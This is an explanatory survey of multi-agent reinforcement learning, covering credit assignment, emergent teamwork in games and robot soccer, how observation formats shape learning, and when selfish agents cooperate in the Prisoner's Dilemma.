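
In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five "heroes" try to destroy each other's base. A game takes about 20,000 steps, so each team makes about 100,000 decisions before it wins or loses. If the reward depends only on the result, a hero that did nothing useful gets the same reward for a win as the teammate that earned it. Working out which actions led to the reward is called credit assignment.

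A shared reward can even discourage an agent from taking part. *Emergent Coordination Through Competition* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2019) points out that one agent may become competent before its teammate. The teammate's exploration then interferes and lowers the reward for both, so the teammate may learn to stay out of the way instead of helping.

One remedy is reward shaping, which adds smaller, more frequent rewards for intermediate events, such as moving the ball towards the goal. The weights of these rewards are hard to choose, because players rewarded too much for running to the ball only chase it. Population-based training can tune the weights by copying the agents that win matches.

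A centralised critic can estimate each agent's contribution more directly. The method in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017), known as COMA, compares the action an agent took with the other actions it could have taken while its teammates did exactly the same. *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning* (2020) gives the formula for the resulting advantage, which in the notation used here is

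Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | oᵢ) · Q(s, (aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ)), summed over agent i's possible actions aᵢ′.

Q is the critic's estimate of the team's return, and a₋ᵢ is the teammates' actual actions. Suppose a player passes or dribbles with equal probability, and the critic estimates a return of 0.6 for the pass and 0.2 for the dribble. The average is 0.4, so passing has an advantage of 0.2 and dribbling has an advantage of −0.2. If the estimate were 0.6 for both actions, both advantages would be 0, and the player would get no credit for its teammates' work. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) explains that subtracting the average does not bias learning because the average does not depend on which action the agent took.

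The method needs good estimates for actions the agent did not take. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) still calls credit assignment a core challenge, and notes that simple counterfactual comparisons require too much computation for teams of language models because these models produce long texts.

### Team spirit in OpenAI Five

A third remedy starts with individual rewards and gradually moves to a team reward. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) applies it to OpenAI Five, which beat the Dota 2 world champions 2–0 in April 2019. Copies of one network controlled the team's five heroes. Each hero earned rewards for its own gold, experience and health, and the team earned rewards for winning and for destroying buildings. The researchers subtracted the opposing team's average reward to keep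 the game zero-sum.

If ρᵢ is hero i's own reward and ρ̄ is the team's average, the hero finally received

rᵢ = (1 − τ)·ρᵢ + τ·ρ̄.

The setting τ is called team spirit. At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same reward. For a team of five, this is the sharing rule Willis and colleagues used, with a retained share of s = 1 − 0.8τ.

The table below illustrates the trade-off with a simple calculation. Suppose each hero's own reward is 1 or −1 with equal probability, depending on its action. The second column gives the weight of that reward in what the hero receives, and the third gives the typical size of the random variation from its four teammates. The last column covers a separate choice, an action that lowers the hero's own reward by 1 and raises a teammate's by 3.

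| Team spirit τ | Weight of own reward | Variation from teammates | Hero's gain from helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.12 | −0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.30 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

When team spirit is low, a hero gets a clear reward signal about its own skills but loses reward by helping teammates. Raising team spirit rewards helping but makes the signal noisier. Starting training with low team spirit and raising it over time lets heroes learn basic skills before they learn to cooperate.

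OpenAI raised τ from 0.3 to 1.0 over ten months of training. In short comparison runs, τ = 0 worked best at the very start and 0.5 worked best a little later. These runs ended far below the final level of skill, so they do not show that 1.0 is best for strong players. A second full training run reached the original agent's level with τ raised only to 0.8, so a completely shared reward was not necessary.

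Berner and colleagues also trained a small-scale version on wins and losses alone. It learned much more slowly but consistently beat a hand-written program and appeared to coordinate its fights late in the game. Some coordination can therefore develop without intermediate rewards.

Acting together does not always help a team. At one stage, all five heroes stayed in a group on one of the map's three main paths and fought whoever came. This brought quick rewards but gave up the resources on the other two paths. The researchers then assigned heroes to paths and penalised them for leaving, so the later spreading out was not purely emergent. A comparison run suggested that the penalty had made little difference.

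### Two-a-side soccer

In Liu and colleagues' soccer game, each player is a simulated sphere with two arms and a box for a head. It can accelerate, turn and jump, and it kicks by spinning. Each player receives the positions and movements of the ball and all the players as numbers. A match lasts up to 45 seconds and ends at the first goal. Players pass through one another, so the researchers did not have to write rules about fouls.

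The researchers trained 32 agents and drew the four players for each match at random, so partners kept changing. The agents learned independently, without a centralised critic. Each agent received rewards for scoring, for running towards the ball and for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal, and a penalty for conceding. Population-based training adjusted the weight and discount factor of each reward separately. The weight on running to the ball soon fell, while the agents came to value goals further in the future.

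The agents moved at random at first and then chased the ball. Teammates crowded around it, and the share of time they spent at least 5 metres apart fell. Later they spread out again and ran less directly at the ball. Liu and colleagues counted a pass whenever two teammates touched the ball in succession. The overall frequency of passes stayed flat, but passes of more than 10 metres became much more common, while interceptions over the same distance did not.

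To test whether players respond to one another, Liu and colleagues introduced a measure called counterfactual policy divergence:

1. Record what a player observes at one moment in a match, and its probabilities for each action.
2. Replace one part of the observation, such as the teammate's position, with another valid value, and leave everything else unchanged.
3. Calculate the new action probabilities.
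4. Measure how far they are from the original ones with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and average over ten replacements and many moments.

Suppose a player kicks left with a probability of 80% when its teammate is on the left, and 20% when the researchers move the teammate to the right. The divergence between these two distributions is 0.83, and it would be 0 if the player ignored its teammate. Researchers cannot measure the teammate's effect from a recording of a match, because the ball, the teammate and the opponents all move at once.

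The ball's position had the largest effect on a player's actions throughout training. The effect of the other players levelled off early, then began to rise after 5 billion training steps, when the players also began to spread out. For much of this period, moving the teammate changed a player's actions more than moving either opponent did. The researchers could measure these effects only on a version of the agent without memory, because memory would have carried over information from the original match.

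The measure shows that a player responds to its teammate, but not whether the response helps. A player that always kicked away from its teammate would get the same 0.83. Liu and colleagues therefore also tested a situation in which passing should help. One player has the ball, two opponents stand in front of it, and a teammate waits on the left or the right. The researchers ran 100 trials for each side with an early and a late version of the same agent.

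| Training steps | Passes on the two sides | Interceptions on the two sides |
|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 0 and 31 | 100 and 90 |
| 80 billion | 76 and 56 | 24 and 27 |

The late version passed far more often on both sides. However, a simple count of passes can mislead, because two teammates can touch the ball in succession by accident. The early agent made 31 passes, even though Liu and colleagues describe it as always trying to dribble.

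### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues studied teamwork in a version of the first-person video game *Quake III Arena* in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018). Two teams try to carry each other's flag back to their own base, and players can "tag" opponents to briefly remove them from the game. The team that has captured the flag more times after five minutes wins. The walls and bases are in new places in every game, so players cannot memorise a route.

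The agents saw only the pixels on their own screens and the points from the scoreboard. They had no communication channel and learned independently. The researchers trained 30 agents together, choosing teammates and opponents of similar skill for each game. Each agent's internal rewards, for events such as capturing a flag, evolved through population-based training. An agent trained only on the final result learned nothing, unlike the Dota 2 agents trained on wins and losses. An agent with hand-tuned rewards improved but remained weaker than strong human players.

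Google DeepMind (2019) describes a tournament in which 40 people played with and against the agents in randomly mixed teams. On maps that neither side had seen, a pair of agents captured an average of 16 more flags per game than a pair of humans. People beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and then with a probability of 5%. Two professional game testers, who could talk to each other, practised for twelve hours against one fixed pair of agents and won only 25% of games.

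Part of the agents' advantage came from reacting to a new opponent faster than humans did (258 milliseconds versus 559) and tagging more accurately (80% of tags hit, versus 48%). When the researchers lowered the agents' accuracy to the human level, the agents still won more often than people did, so accuracy does not explain the whole difference. Better navigation or better teamwork could explain the rest.

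Jaderberg and colleagues treat a mixed human-agent team's win as evidence that agents can cooperate with unfamiliar partners. But the agent may simply have been a strong player on its own. Pairing it with a teammate that does nothing would show how much the human contributed. Survey participants rated the agents as more collaborative than human players, but these ratings reflect people's impressions rather than the agents' effect on their partners' play.

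The agents also learned to defend their own base and to wait in the opponents' base for a flag to reappear. Midway through training, they learned to follow a teammate who was carrying the flag. They stopped doing so later, when they were better players, though an observer might regard following the carrier as the clearest example of teamwork.

### Humanoid football

*From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021) gave the players human-shaped bodies with 56 separately controlled joint movements. The players had to learn to stand and run before they could pass, so the researchers divided training into three stages.

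| Stage | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Movement | Imitating about 105 minutes of motion recordings of human footballers | A module that turns general intentions into joint movements |
| Drills | Following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, kicking to a target | Four reusable skills |
| Matches | Two-a-side games within a population of 16 agents | A complete player |

In matches, the agents earned rewards for goals, for running to the ball and for moving it towards the opponents' goal. They lost some reward when their movements strayed too far from the four skills. None of the match rewards was specifically for passing, although one of the drills had taught the agents to kick to a distant target. Both players in a team used the same policy, so each agent had to coordinate only with a copy of itself. Training took 80 billion steps, or about six weeks, and the researchers repeated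 it with three separate populations.

As in the earlier soccer game, the players first learned to chase the ball and then to share the work:

| Measure | Early in training | After 80 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time with exactly one teammate within 2 metres of the ball | Falling during the first 24 hours | Over 85% |
| Effect of moving the ball, compared with moving the teammate | 40 times as large | Less than 5 times |
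| Effect of moving the ball, compared with moving either opponent | 700 times as large | Less than 10 times |
| Kicks towards the teammate's side in a set situation | Under 50% | 60% |

By the end, 6% of touches were passes of at least 5 metres, and about 40% of those passes travelled more than 10 metres. The player without the ball often ran up the field before its teammate kicked.

The drills were essential. Without them, players in two populations rolled across the pitch, and those in the third fell on the ball and hit it with their hands. When players had the drills but were rewarded only for goals, they scored but could not get up after a fall.

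The researchers also tried rewarding teamwork directly, with bonuses for kicking towards a teammate and for spreading out. These teams played worse. Most of their behaviour was similar to that of teams without the bonuses, but the ball moved towards the opponents' goal about 30% more slowly. The bonuses may have conflicted with the aim of scoring, and a population of 16 may have been too small to balance so many rewards.

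Liu and colleagues attribute the teamwork to the pressure of playing against other teams. The comparisons support part of this explanation, since coordination developed without a reward for it. But every version trained against opponents that were also learning, so, as in Hill's experiment, it is unclear whether the opponents had to keep improving for teamwork to develop.

### Teamwork or keeping out of the way

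Players may spread out for at least three reasons: they are cooperating, they are avoiding collisions, or one of them has learned to leave the game to its teammate. The 85% figure is consistent with all three, because it only counts how many players are near the ball. Counterfactual divergence doesn't distinguish cooperation from collision avoidance either, since a player must respond to its teammate's position to avoid it.

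The following measurements can distinguish the explanations:

| Measurement | If players only avoid collisions | If players work together |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing when players cannot collide | Disappears with further training | Remains |
| Direction of kicks when the teammate changes sides | Does not favour the teammate's side | Follows the teammate |
| Scoring chances where the teammate waits | Do not improve | Improve |
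| Distance from a motionless body in the teammate's place | Stays the same | Changes, because the body cannot receive a pass |

The first soccer game meets the first condition because its players learned to spread out even though they could not collide. They could still interfere with each other by both kicking the ball, but passes towards a waiting teammate increased greatly, so avoidance alone is unlikely to explain why they spread out.

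The humanoid players could collide, so their spacing is weaker evidence of teamwork. Early in training, they tended to kick away from their teammate, which Liu and colleagues suggest may have helped them avoid obstructing each other. The later figure of 60% is only modest evidence of teamwork, since a player that ignored its teammate would score about 50%.

A measure from professional sports analysis provides stronger support. It estimates how likely a player without the ball is to score, based on whether a pass can reach the player and whether a goal from there is likely. For passes of at least 15 metres, this value rose significantly during training. Merely avoiding a teammate would not lead a player to such positions. A test with a motionless teammate would also help to identify a player that has merely stopped taking part, since that player would keep away from the ball even when its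 teammate could not play.

### Physical robots

In *Learning Agile Soccer Skills for a Bipedal Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Moran and colleagues (2023) trained policies in simulation and transferred them to humanoid robots 51 centimetres tall. A motion-capture system gave each robot the positions of its opponent and the ball. In one-on-one play, the robots learned to step between the ball and their own goal when the opponent had the ball. In tests, a robot got up and scored within 10 seconds in 29 of 50 attempts, compared with 35 of 50 in simulation.

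In preliminary two-a-side experiments, an agent did not approach the ball if its teammate was closer. Haarnoja and colleagues call this division of labour a simple form of collaboration, and add that the agents also moved less agilely. Avoidance could also explain this spacing. The one-a-side reward included a penalty for moving towards an opponent less than 1 metre away. If the two-a-side version applied a similar penalty to teammates, the agents had a direct incentive to keep apart.

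Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, trained four-legged robots to play soccer in teams. One level of the system controls movement skills, and a higher level, trained with a multi-agent version of PPO and a form of fictitious play, chooses among strategies. They report coordinated passing, interceptions and changing roles. The robots played matches against one another and with people, indoors and outdoors.

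On 23 September 2026, the robotics company Skild AI announced that its model S1 had learned soccer from 140 years of simulated play against recent versions of itself. The company's own account, *Physical Self-Play* (2026), states that the model's only objective was to score. It learned to dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle, and then played on a physical humanoid robot. The company published videos but no match statistics.

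The single objective applies only to the last stage of training. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that drills based on human reference came before the self-play, much as in the simulated humanoid football. S1 had also learned from videos of people. The announcement describes play against an opponent but without teammates, so it is evidence about competition and physical skill, not about teamwork. Skild AI plans to study larger teams in its next release.

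## How the form of the observation changes behaviour

The form of the observation can change what agents learn even when the rules and rewards stay the same. The robots that Haarnoja and colleagues trained for one-on-one soccer received the positions of the ball and the opponent from a motion-capture system. A robot with only a camera on its head can play the same game for the same reward, but it has to find the ball first and may then lose sight of it.

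### Five forms of input

| Form | What it contains | What it leaves out | What the network must work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen pixels | The colour or brightness of each point on the screen | Anything off the screen; movement, if there is only one image | Which pixels belong to which object |
| List of numbers | Coordinates, speeds and scores in a fixed order | Whatever the designers did not list | How the numbers relate, such as the distance between two players |
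| Spatial feature maps | One grid for each property, such as the positions of one team | Exact positions within a cell; properties without a grid | Which patterns of neighbouring cells matter |
| List of entities | One entry for each visible unit or object, with its properties | Entities out of sight | Which entries matter and how they affect one another |
| First-person images | The view from the agent's own position | Everything behind the agent or behind an obstacle | Where the agent is, where unseen objects are and where to look next |

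Like the Pong agents, the agents in *FightLadder* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2024) learn from screen pixels. *FightLadder* is a platform for two-player fighting games such as *Street Fighter II*. Each agent receives a colour image of 128 by 100 pixels that shows both fighters, their health bars and the timer. Several consecutive images can be stacked to show movement. Li and colleagues consider lists of numbers "arguably easier" to learn from than images.

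Feature maps keep the layout of a screen but remove the need to recognise objects. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017) introduced a research interface to the game in which separate grids give each unit's type, owner and health. A coarse set covers the whole map, and a detailed set covers the area under a movable camera. The grids show the terrain from directly above, so a unit has the same size wherever it stands. The researchers played the game from these grids and found that 64 by 64 cells were enough to control small units. Players still have to send out scouts, because the grids do not reveal areas that their units cannot see.

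The hide-and-seek agents received their observations as lists of entities. Their network turned each box, ramp and agent into a set of numbers, using the same parameters for every entity of the same type. A mechanism called attention then determined how much each entity influenced the processing of the others, and the network averaged the results. The order of the boxes therefore made no difference and their number could vary, so the agents could cope with extra hiders and ramps, whereas a fixed list of numbers has no place for a third ramp. According to *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, a simpler network that only averaged the entities needed more games to reach ramp defence, but slightly less time, because attention takes more computation.

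### Possible strategies and strategies found in training

The form of the observation limits which strategies are possible, as in the five-cell corridor. It also influences which of these strategies an agent finds within its training budget.

Comparing two inputs can sometimes separate these effects. Suppose that a program could calculate input B from input A. Any policy that works with B then has an equivalent that works with A, which first calculates B and then acts in the same way. Against a fixed opponent, it follows that

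best possible return with A ≥ best possible return with B.

If agents trained on B score higher anyway, good strategies must have been easier to learn from B. The opponent has to be fixed because one that keeps learning might change its play when the agent's input changes.

### Football from pixels, numbers and maps

Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019), in *Google Research Football*, compared several inputs in a simulated 11-a-side football game. The network controlled one player at a time, normally the one with the ball, while scripted rules moved the teammates. The inputs were:

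- **Number list:** 115 numbers, including the players' coordinates, the ball's direction and which team has the ball.
- **Grey pixels:** the screen image, reduced to 96 by 72 pixels without colour.
- **Map:** four grids of the same size, which mark the home team, the away team, the ball and the player under the agent's control.
- **Stacked maps:** the same grids for several consecutive steps, which reveal movement.

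All agents learned with IMPALA, a policy-gradient method that collects data from games running on many machines at once. They received a reward of 1 for scoring a goal and −1 for conceding one, plus up to 1 per match for bringing the ball closer to the opponents' goal. The table gives the average goal difference per match.

| Input | After 100 million steps | After 500 million steps |
|---|---|---|
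| Number list | 2.42 ± 0.46 | 5.73 ± 0.28 |
| Grey pixels | −0.82 ± 0.26 | 7.18 ± 0.85 |
| Map | 5.94 ± 0.86 | 9.75 ± 4.15 |
| Stacked maps | 7.62 ± 0.67 | 12.89 ± 0.51 |

Agents given numbers did better early in training, but agents given pixels later overtook them. After 100 million steps, the agents with pixels were still losing, but after 500 million they were ahead by about one and a half goals. All four scores were still much higher at the second measurement than at the first, so neither column shows the best that an input allows.

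The single map led to a higher score than the number list at both points, most clearly at the first, mainly because it is easier to learn from. The list contains everything needed to draw the map, as well as the ball's direction, so it permits at least as good a policy. The map is likely easier to learn from because image networks apply the same small filters everywhere on a grid. Once such a network has learned to recognise a defender next to an attacker, it can do so anywhere on the pitch. A network that reads a list has to learn which pairs of coordinates to compare.

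The result for pixels is harder to interpret because that input also lost information. The original 1,280 by 720 pixel screen includes a small map of all the players. Each pixel in the reduced image covers about 133 original pixels, so much of the map's detail probably disappeared. Converting the image to grey also made the teams' colours harder to tell apart.

The opponent was a scripted program at its "easy" setting, so the table shows how well each input helped agents beat one weak, unchanging team. Scores against one team may not reflect general strength. In a separate experiment, Kurach and colleagues trained agent A against the scripted team at medium difficulty and agent B against a fixed copy of A. B beat A by an average of 11.93 goals but roughly drew with the scripted team, which A had beaten by 4.25. Researchers would have to repeat the comparison with self-play to find out whether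 maps also help agents that face learning opponents.

### Local and global views in microRTS

An observation that gives an agent more information can also come with a harder decision. In *Comparing Observation and Action Representations for Deep Reinforcement Learning in μRTS*, Huang and Ontañón (2019) trained agents to harvest resources in MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which workers collect resources and carry them to a base. Each agent had two workers and no active enemy. It received a reward of 10 for picking up a resource and 10 for delivering it.

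With the global view, the agent saw the whole map and chose a cell, an action and a direction. If the cell did not contain one of its workers, nothing happened. With the local view, the program selected each worker in turn. The agent saw only the 3-by-3 or 5-by-5 block of cells around that worker and chose an action and a direction. Each version trained three times on each map, for 2 million steps each time. The table gives the average amount of resources gathered in tests.

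| Agent | 4-by-4 map | 6-by-6 map | 8-by-8 map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random valid actions | 11.87 | 2.00 | 0.87 |
| Global view | 13.13 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Local view, 3 by 3 | 67.20 | 3.53 | 0.20 |
| Local view, 5 by 5 | 33.40 | 3.93 | 0.00 |

On the smallest map, the agent with the global view learned to use only one of its two workers, while the agent with the 3-by-3 view used both. On the larger maps, agents with the local view often tried to harvest again while already carrying a resource. The random agent had an advantage because it chose only among valid actions, while the others had to learn which actions were valid.

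Huang and Ontañón suspect that the local agents did better because they did not have to pick a worker. The difficulty of that choice supports their explanation, since a randomly chosen cell contains a worker one time in 8 on the 4-by-4 map and one time in 32 on the 8-by-8 map. The amount of input cannot fully explain the difference, because on the smallest map the 5-by-5 view covers more cells than the map, yet agents using it harvested about two and a half times as much as those with the global view. But the experiment changed the observation and the action together. Testing an agent that sees the whole map while the program still selects the worker would isolate the effect of the view.

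### Robot soccer through a camera

In *Learning Robot Soccer from Egocentric Vision with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tirumala, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) replaced the motion-capture input of the earlier one-on-one soccer robots with a webcam on the robot's head. The policy received a 40-by-30-pixel colour image, the robot's joint positions and motion-sensor readings, and it used a recurrent network for memory. The researchers kept the earlier study's reward, which has no term for finding or watching the ball.

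All the training took place in simulation. The researchers used 250 to 300 photographs of the real pitch to build a neural model that can render the scene from any viewpoint, and the simulator drew the ball and the opponent on top. They made four models with different lighting and backgrounds and picked one at random for each episode. The critic received the true positions and velocities of the ball and the opponent, which the policy never saw.

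The agents first learned two separate skills, getting up from the ground and scoring against an opponent that moved at random. A second stage combined the skills in one policy, which played against earlier versions of itself. Rendering an image at every step made training slow, so the researchers also reused recorded play from previous experiments.

The agents learned active perception, which means acting to obtain information. They turned on the spot until the ball came into view, walked to it and lined up a shot. They also moved into the way of an opponent's shot, and they could score when the goal was out of view. An agent that always receives the ball's position has no reason to search for it, so the searching depends on the form of the observation.

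Tirumala and colleagues tested the tracking separately by letting a simulated robot move only its head. The ball started in front of the robot and rolled in a random direction at up to 1 metre per second. They measured the angle between the centre of the camera's view and the ball over 16 episodes of 100 steps. The learned policy kept the ball in view much better than a camera that faced straight ahead. A physical robot also followed balls of various colours and sizes with its head.

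Tracking is emergent because the robot is not directly rewarded for it, but the researchers made it easier by letting the head joints move further than in the earlier study, so that the robot could search more freely. Other projects have rewarded robots directly for useful camera movements.

The researchers also trained probes, simple models that estimate a chosen quantity from the policy network's internal activity, without changing the policy. The probes could estimate where the agent and the ball were on the pitch, and their estimates became more certain as the agent looked around. The probes kept tracking the ball after the agent had kicked it out of view, so the activity also carried information about the ball's speed and direction. Estimates of the opponent's position were less accurate, and all estimates were slightly worse on the physical robot. The probes show that the network holds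 this information, but they do not show how the policy uses it.

For comparison, another agent received the true positions and velocities of the ball and the opponent, and the position of the goal. In the shooting test, the robot started on the ground in its own half and had 12 seconds to get up and score past an opponent that stood still.

| Measure | True positions | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed (metres per second) | 0.51 ± 0.01 | 0.52 ± 0.02 |
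| Turning speed (radians per second) | 3.17 ± 0.12 | 2.78 ± 0.08 |
| Kicking power (metres per second) | 2.03 ± 0.19 | 1.95 ± 0.31 |
| Share of shots scored in simulation | 0.82 ± 0.05 | 0.86 ± 0.04 |
| Share of shots scored on physical robots | 0.58 ± 0.07 | 0.40 ± 0.11 |

The agents turn at different speeds because their inputs differ. The turning test starts with the ball behind the agent. An agent that is given the ball's position can turn round at once, while an agent with a camera has to look for the ball first. In the walking test, the researchers moved the ball from about 4 metres away to about 3 because the camera's image was too small for the agent to see it at the original distance.

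In simulation, the two agents scored about equally often over 250 attempts each. On physical robots both scored less often, and the rate of the agent with the camera fell further. Tirumala and colleagues mention motion blur and changes in lighting as additional problems for a camera. But the agent with the camera made only 20 attempts on the robot and scored 8 goals, a rate of 0.40. The other agent's rate of 0.58 equals the 29 goals in 50 attempts from Haarnoja and colleagues' study, where the time limit was 10 seconds, and its margin of error also fits 50 attempts. The two rates may therefore come from different experiments. The gap of 0.18 is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so chance could account for it.

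A further experiment tested whether an agent that relies on a camera can learn from one that is given true positions. The researchers recorded games played by the second agent and rendered the view from a camera on its head. Training with these recordings worked better than training from scratch, but clearly worse than training with recordings from agents that used the camera. This is probably because an agent with true positions never has to coordinate its head with its body, so its games contain no examples of searching.

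Neither the head test nor the shooting test involved an active opponent. They show that a reward for playing soccer is enough to produce active perception, but not that competition contributed to it. An agent trained alone to score into an empty goal might learn to search for the ball just as well.

### Exploration bonuses in hide-and-seek

The choice of description also matters when it determines the reward. An exploration bonus pays an agent for reaching states that it has seldom visited. The researchers behind *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* tested such bonuses in the hide-and-seek arena without the game itself. They wanted to know whether curiosity would lead agents to use the boxes, as competition had. The bonus for a state S was

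0.1 / √N(S),

where N(S) is the number of visits to that state so far. The first visit pays 0.1 and the hundredth pays 0.01. Positions and speeds can take endlessly many values, so the researchers divided each one into 30 ranges and treated all values in the same range as equal.

They compared three descriptions of the state:

| What the bonus counted | Agents in the arena | Movement of boxes |
|---|---|---|
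| The positions of the boxes | 1 | Most |
| The positions, rotation and velocity of the boxes | 1 | Much less |
| Everything in the agents' observations | 1–3 | Much less |

The likely reason is the number of possible states. A box's position on the floor takes two numbers, each with 30 possible values, which gives 30² = 900 combinations. Adding one number for rotation and two for velocity raises this to 30⁵, or about 24 million. Spinning or nudging a box in one place can then keep producing "new" states, so the agent has little reason to carry it elsewhere. If the description includes the agent itself, walking about also produces new states. If only the positions of the boxes count, an agent that leaves them alone keeps revisiting the same state, and its bonus shrinks.

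The third version also had up to three agents instead of one, so the fuller description may not have caused all of the change. A different bonus, which rewards an agent for reaching states that a second network predicts badly, did slightly better than counting with the full description.

The researchers conclude that exploration bonuses in complex worlds require someone to choose the interesting properties by hand, while hide-and-seek does not. The experiment supports the first part of this claim. The choice of properties also affects what counts as emergent. A bonus for new box positions comes close to rewarding box movement directly, so the resulting movement is less surprising than the forts in hide-and-seek. In these experiments, the description used for the bonus changed the agent's reward, but the policy still received its usual observations.

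### Fairness in matches against humans

In matches between agents and people, the two sides usually receive the same game in different forms. OpenAI Five, for example, received about 16,000 values directly from Dota 2 at each step instead of seeing the screen. Berner and colleagues limited these values to information a human player could also obtain, but the agent got all of it at once, while a person has to move the camera and click on units to read their details.

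In its first matches against professionals, in December 2018, AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) explains that the agent received the properties of all visible units on the map without moving a camera. A human player sees only one part of the map in detail and has to decide where to look. DeepMind reported that AlphaStar still switched its attention between places about 30 times a minute, similar to the two professionals.

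DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera. On the company's internal rating scale, it became almost as strong as a new agent without this restriction. MaNa beat a prototype of the camera version that had trained for seven days. DeepMind concluded that the earlier victories came from better decisions, not the direct interface. The ratings support this conclusion only in part, because they measure strength against other versions of AlphaStar. The loss to MaNa is only weak evidence against it, since it was one game and the agents that had beaten MaNa had trained for longer.

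The final AlphaStar, which Vinyals and colleagues tested in anonymous online games, also used a camera. It could give orders to its own units anywhere, but it could target enemy units only within the camera's view. Its input was still a list of units, including every enemy unit that its own units could see, with some properties missing for those outside the camera's view. The researchers also limited how many actions the agent could take per minute, and a professional player approved the conditions.

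A separate comparison measured the effect of the camera restriction on agents trained only to imitate human games. The restriction lowered their win rate against a strong built-in program from 96% to 87%. The comparison does not show how much of this gap would remain after reinforcement learning.

DeepMind (2019) states that the final AlphaStar agent played with "the same maps and conditions as human players", which describes the rules of the online games but not the form of the input. Oriol Vinyals, who led the project, told Rock Paper Shotgun that AlphaStar never got information that a human camera view could not in principle provide, but that its perception was different because "it sees numbers". A person has to recognise a damaged unit in a crowded battle and estimate its health from a small bar, while AlphaStar could read the exact value from its input.

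## What agents observe about one another, and when selfish agents cooperate

An agent's observation can also include information about other agents, such as their past actions or their identity. In mixed-motive games, this information affects whether agents that pursue only their own reward learn to cooperate. Researchers often study this in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Because cooperation in that game is a single action, rather than a matter of degree as in Gathering and Wolfpack, researchers can more easily control what each agent knows about its partner.

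### One remembered move

Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, use these payoffs:

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 0.2, 0.2 | −0.3, 0.3 |
| **Defect** | 0.3, −0.3 | −0.2, −0.2 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 0.1 and raises its partner's by 0.5, whatever the partner does. If agents can neither see past actions nor infer them from their rewards, an agent's choice has no effect on what its partner does later. Each defection then adds 0.1 to the agent's reward without reducing its later rewards, so a selfish agent does best by defecting in every round.

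A partner that sees one past action can play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous action. The table gives total returns for a discount factor of γ = 0.99.

| Policy | Against a partner that cooperates at random half the time | Against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | −5 | 20 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 0.03 | 0.15 |
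| Always defect | 5 | −19.5 |

Against tit-for-tat, defecting raises an agent's reward by 0.1 now and lowers it by 0.5 in the next round. Cooperating is therefore better when 0.5γ is more than 0.1, that is, when γ is above 0.2.

Agents that remember one previous move can play tit-for-tat, but they may still not learn it. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, trained pairs of independent learners that saw both players' previous actions. The game gave each agent a reward of −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. After 50 training runs, the average reward was −1.98, so the agents almost always defected.

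### Choosing a partner

Reciprocity is harder in a large group, because an agent may never again meet the partner that cheated it. Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019), in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*, trained a population of independent Q-learners that saw only each other's most recent action. With random pairing, the agents quickly learned to defect. When each agent could choose its partner, behaviour went through four phases:

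1. At first nearly all agents defect, because they have not yet learned to choose well.
2. From about episode 2,500, agents pick partners that have just cooperated and defect against them.
3. After about episode 5,000, more and more agents learn to retaliate, and exploitation declines.
4. After about episode 15,000, most agents play tit-for-tat and most encounters end in mutual cooperation.

Cooperating attracts partners, and in this version extra games never lower an agent's total payoff because the lowest payoff is 0. Retaliating puts off potential partners, who can't distinguish a defection that punished a cheat from any other defection. In the third phase, agents that always cooperated therefore earned more than those that played tit-for-tat, although they depended on the tit-for-tat agents to keep exploiters in check.

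More random exploration moved the population through the phases faster but led to less cooperation at the end. With too little exploration, the agents did not reach the cooperative phase even after twice as many episodes.

Partner choice can make cooperation worthwhile even if agents never react to what a partner did. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) proved this in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* for agents that each cooperate with a certain probability, which learning adjusts between episodes. An agent that cooperates gives up c, and its partner gains b. A pair stays together only if both cooperate, and otherwise each agent gets a random new partner.

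Let y be a partner's probability of cooperating and μ the population average. An agent that defects in round 1 always gets a new partner, who cooperates with an average probability of μ. An agent that cooperates keeps its partner with probability y, so it tends to keep the more cooperative ones. In round 2 it meets cooperation with an average probability of

average of [y² + (1 − y)·μ] = μ + (average of y² − μ²).

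The term in brackets on the right is the variance of y, a measure of how much the agents differ. Over two rounds, the advantage of cooperating is therefore

b · variance − 2c.

If every agent cooperates half the time, the variance is 0 and a new partner is no worse than the old one. If half the agents always cooperate and half never do, the variance is 1/4, the highest possible. Over two rounds, cooperation can therefore benefit an agent only if b > 8c. Russell and colleagues state the weaker condition b > 4c. The required ratio of b to c is lower in longer episodes.

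The same formula applies if pairs stay together only when both defect, because defectors then get stuck with one another. If pairs always stay or always separate, an agent's action doesn't affect whom it meets next, and the population ends up defecting.
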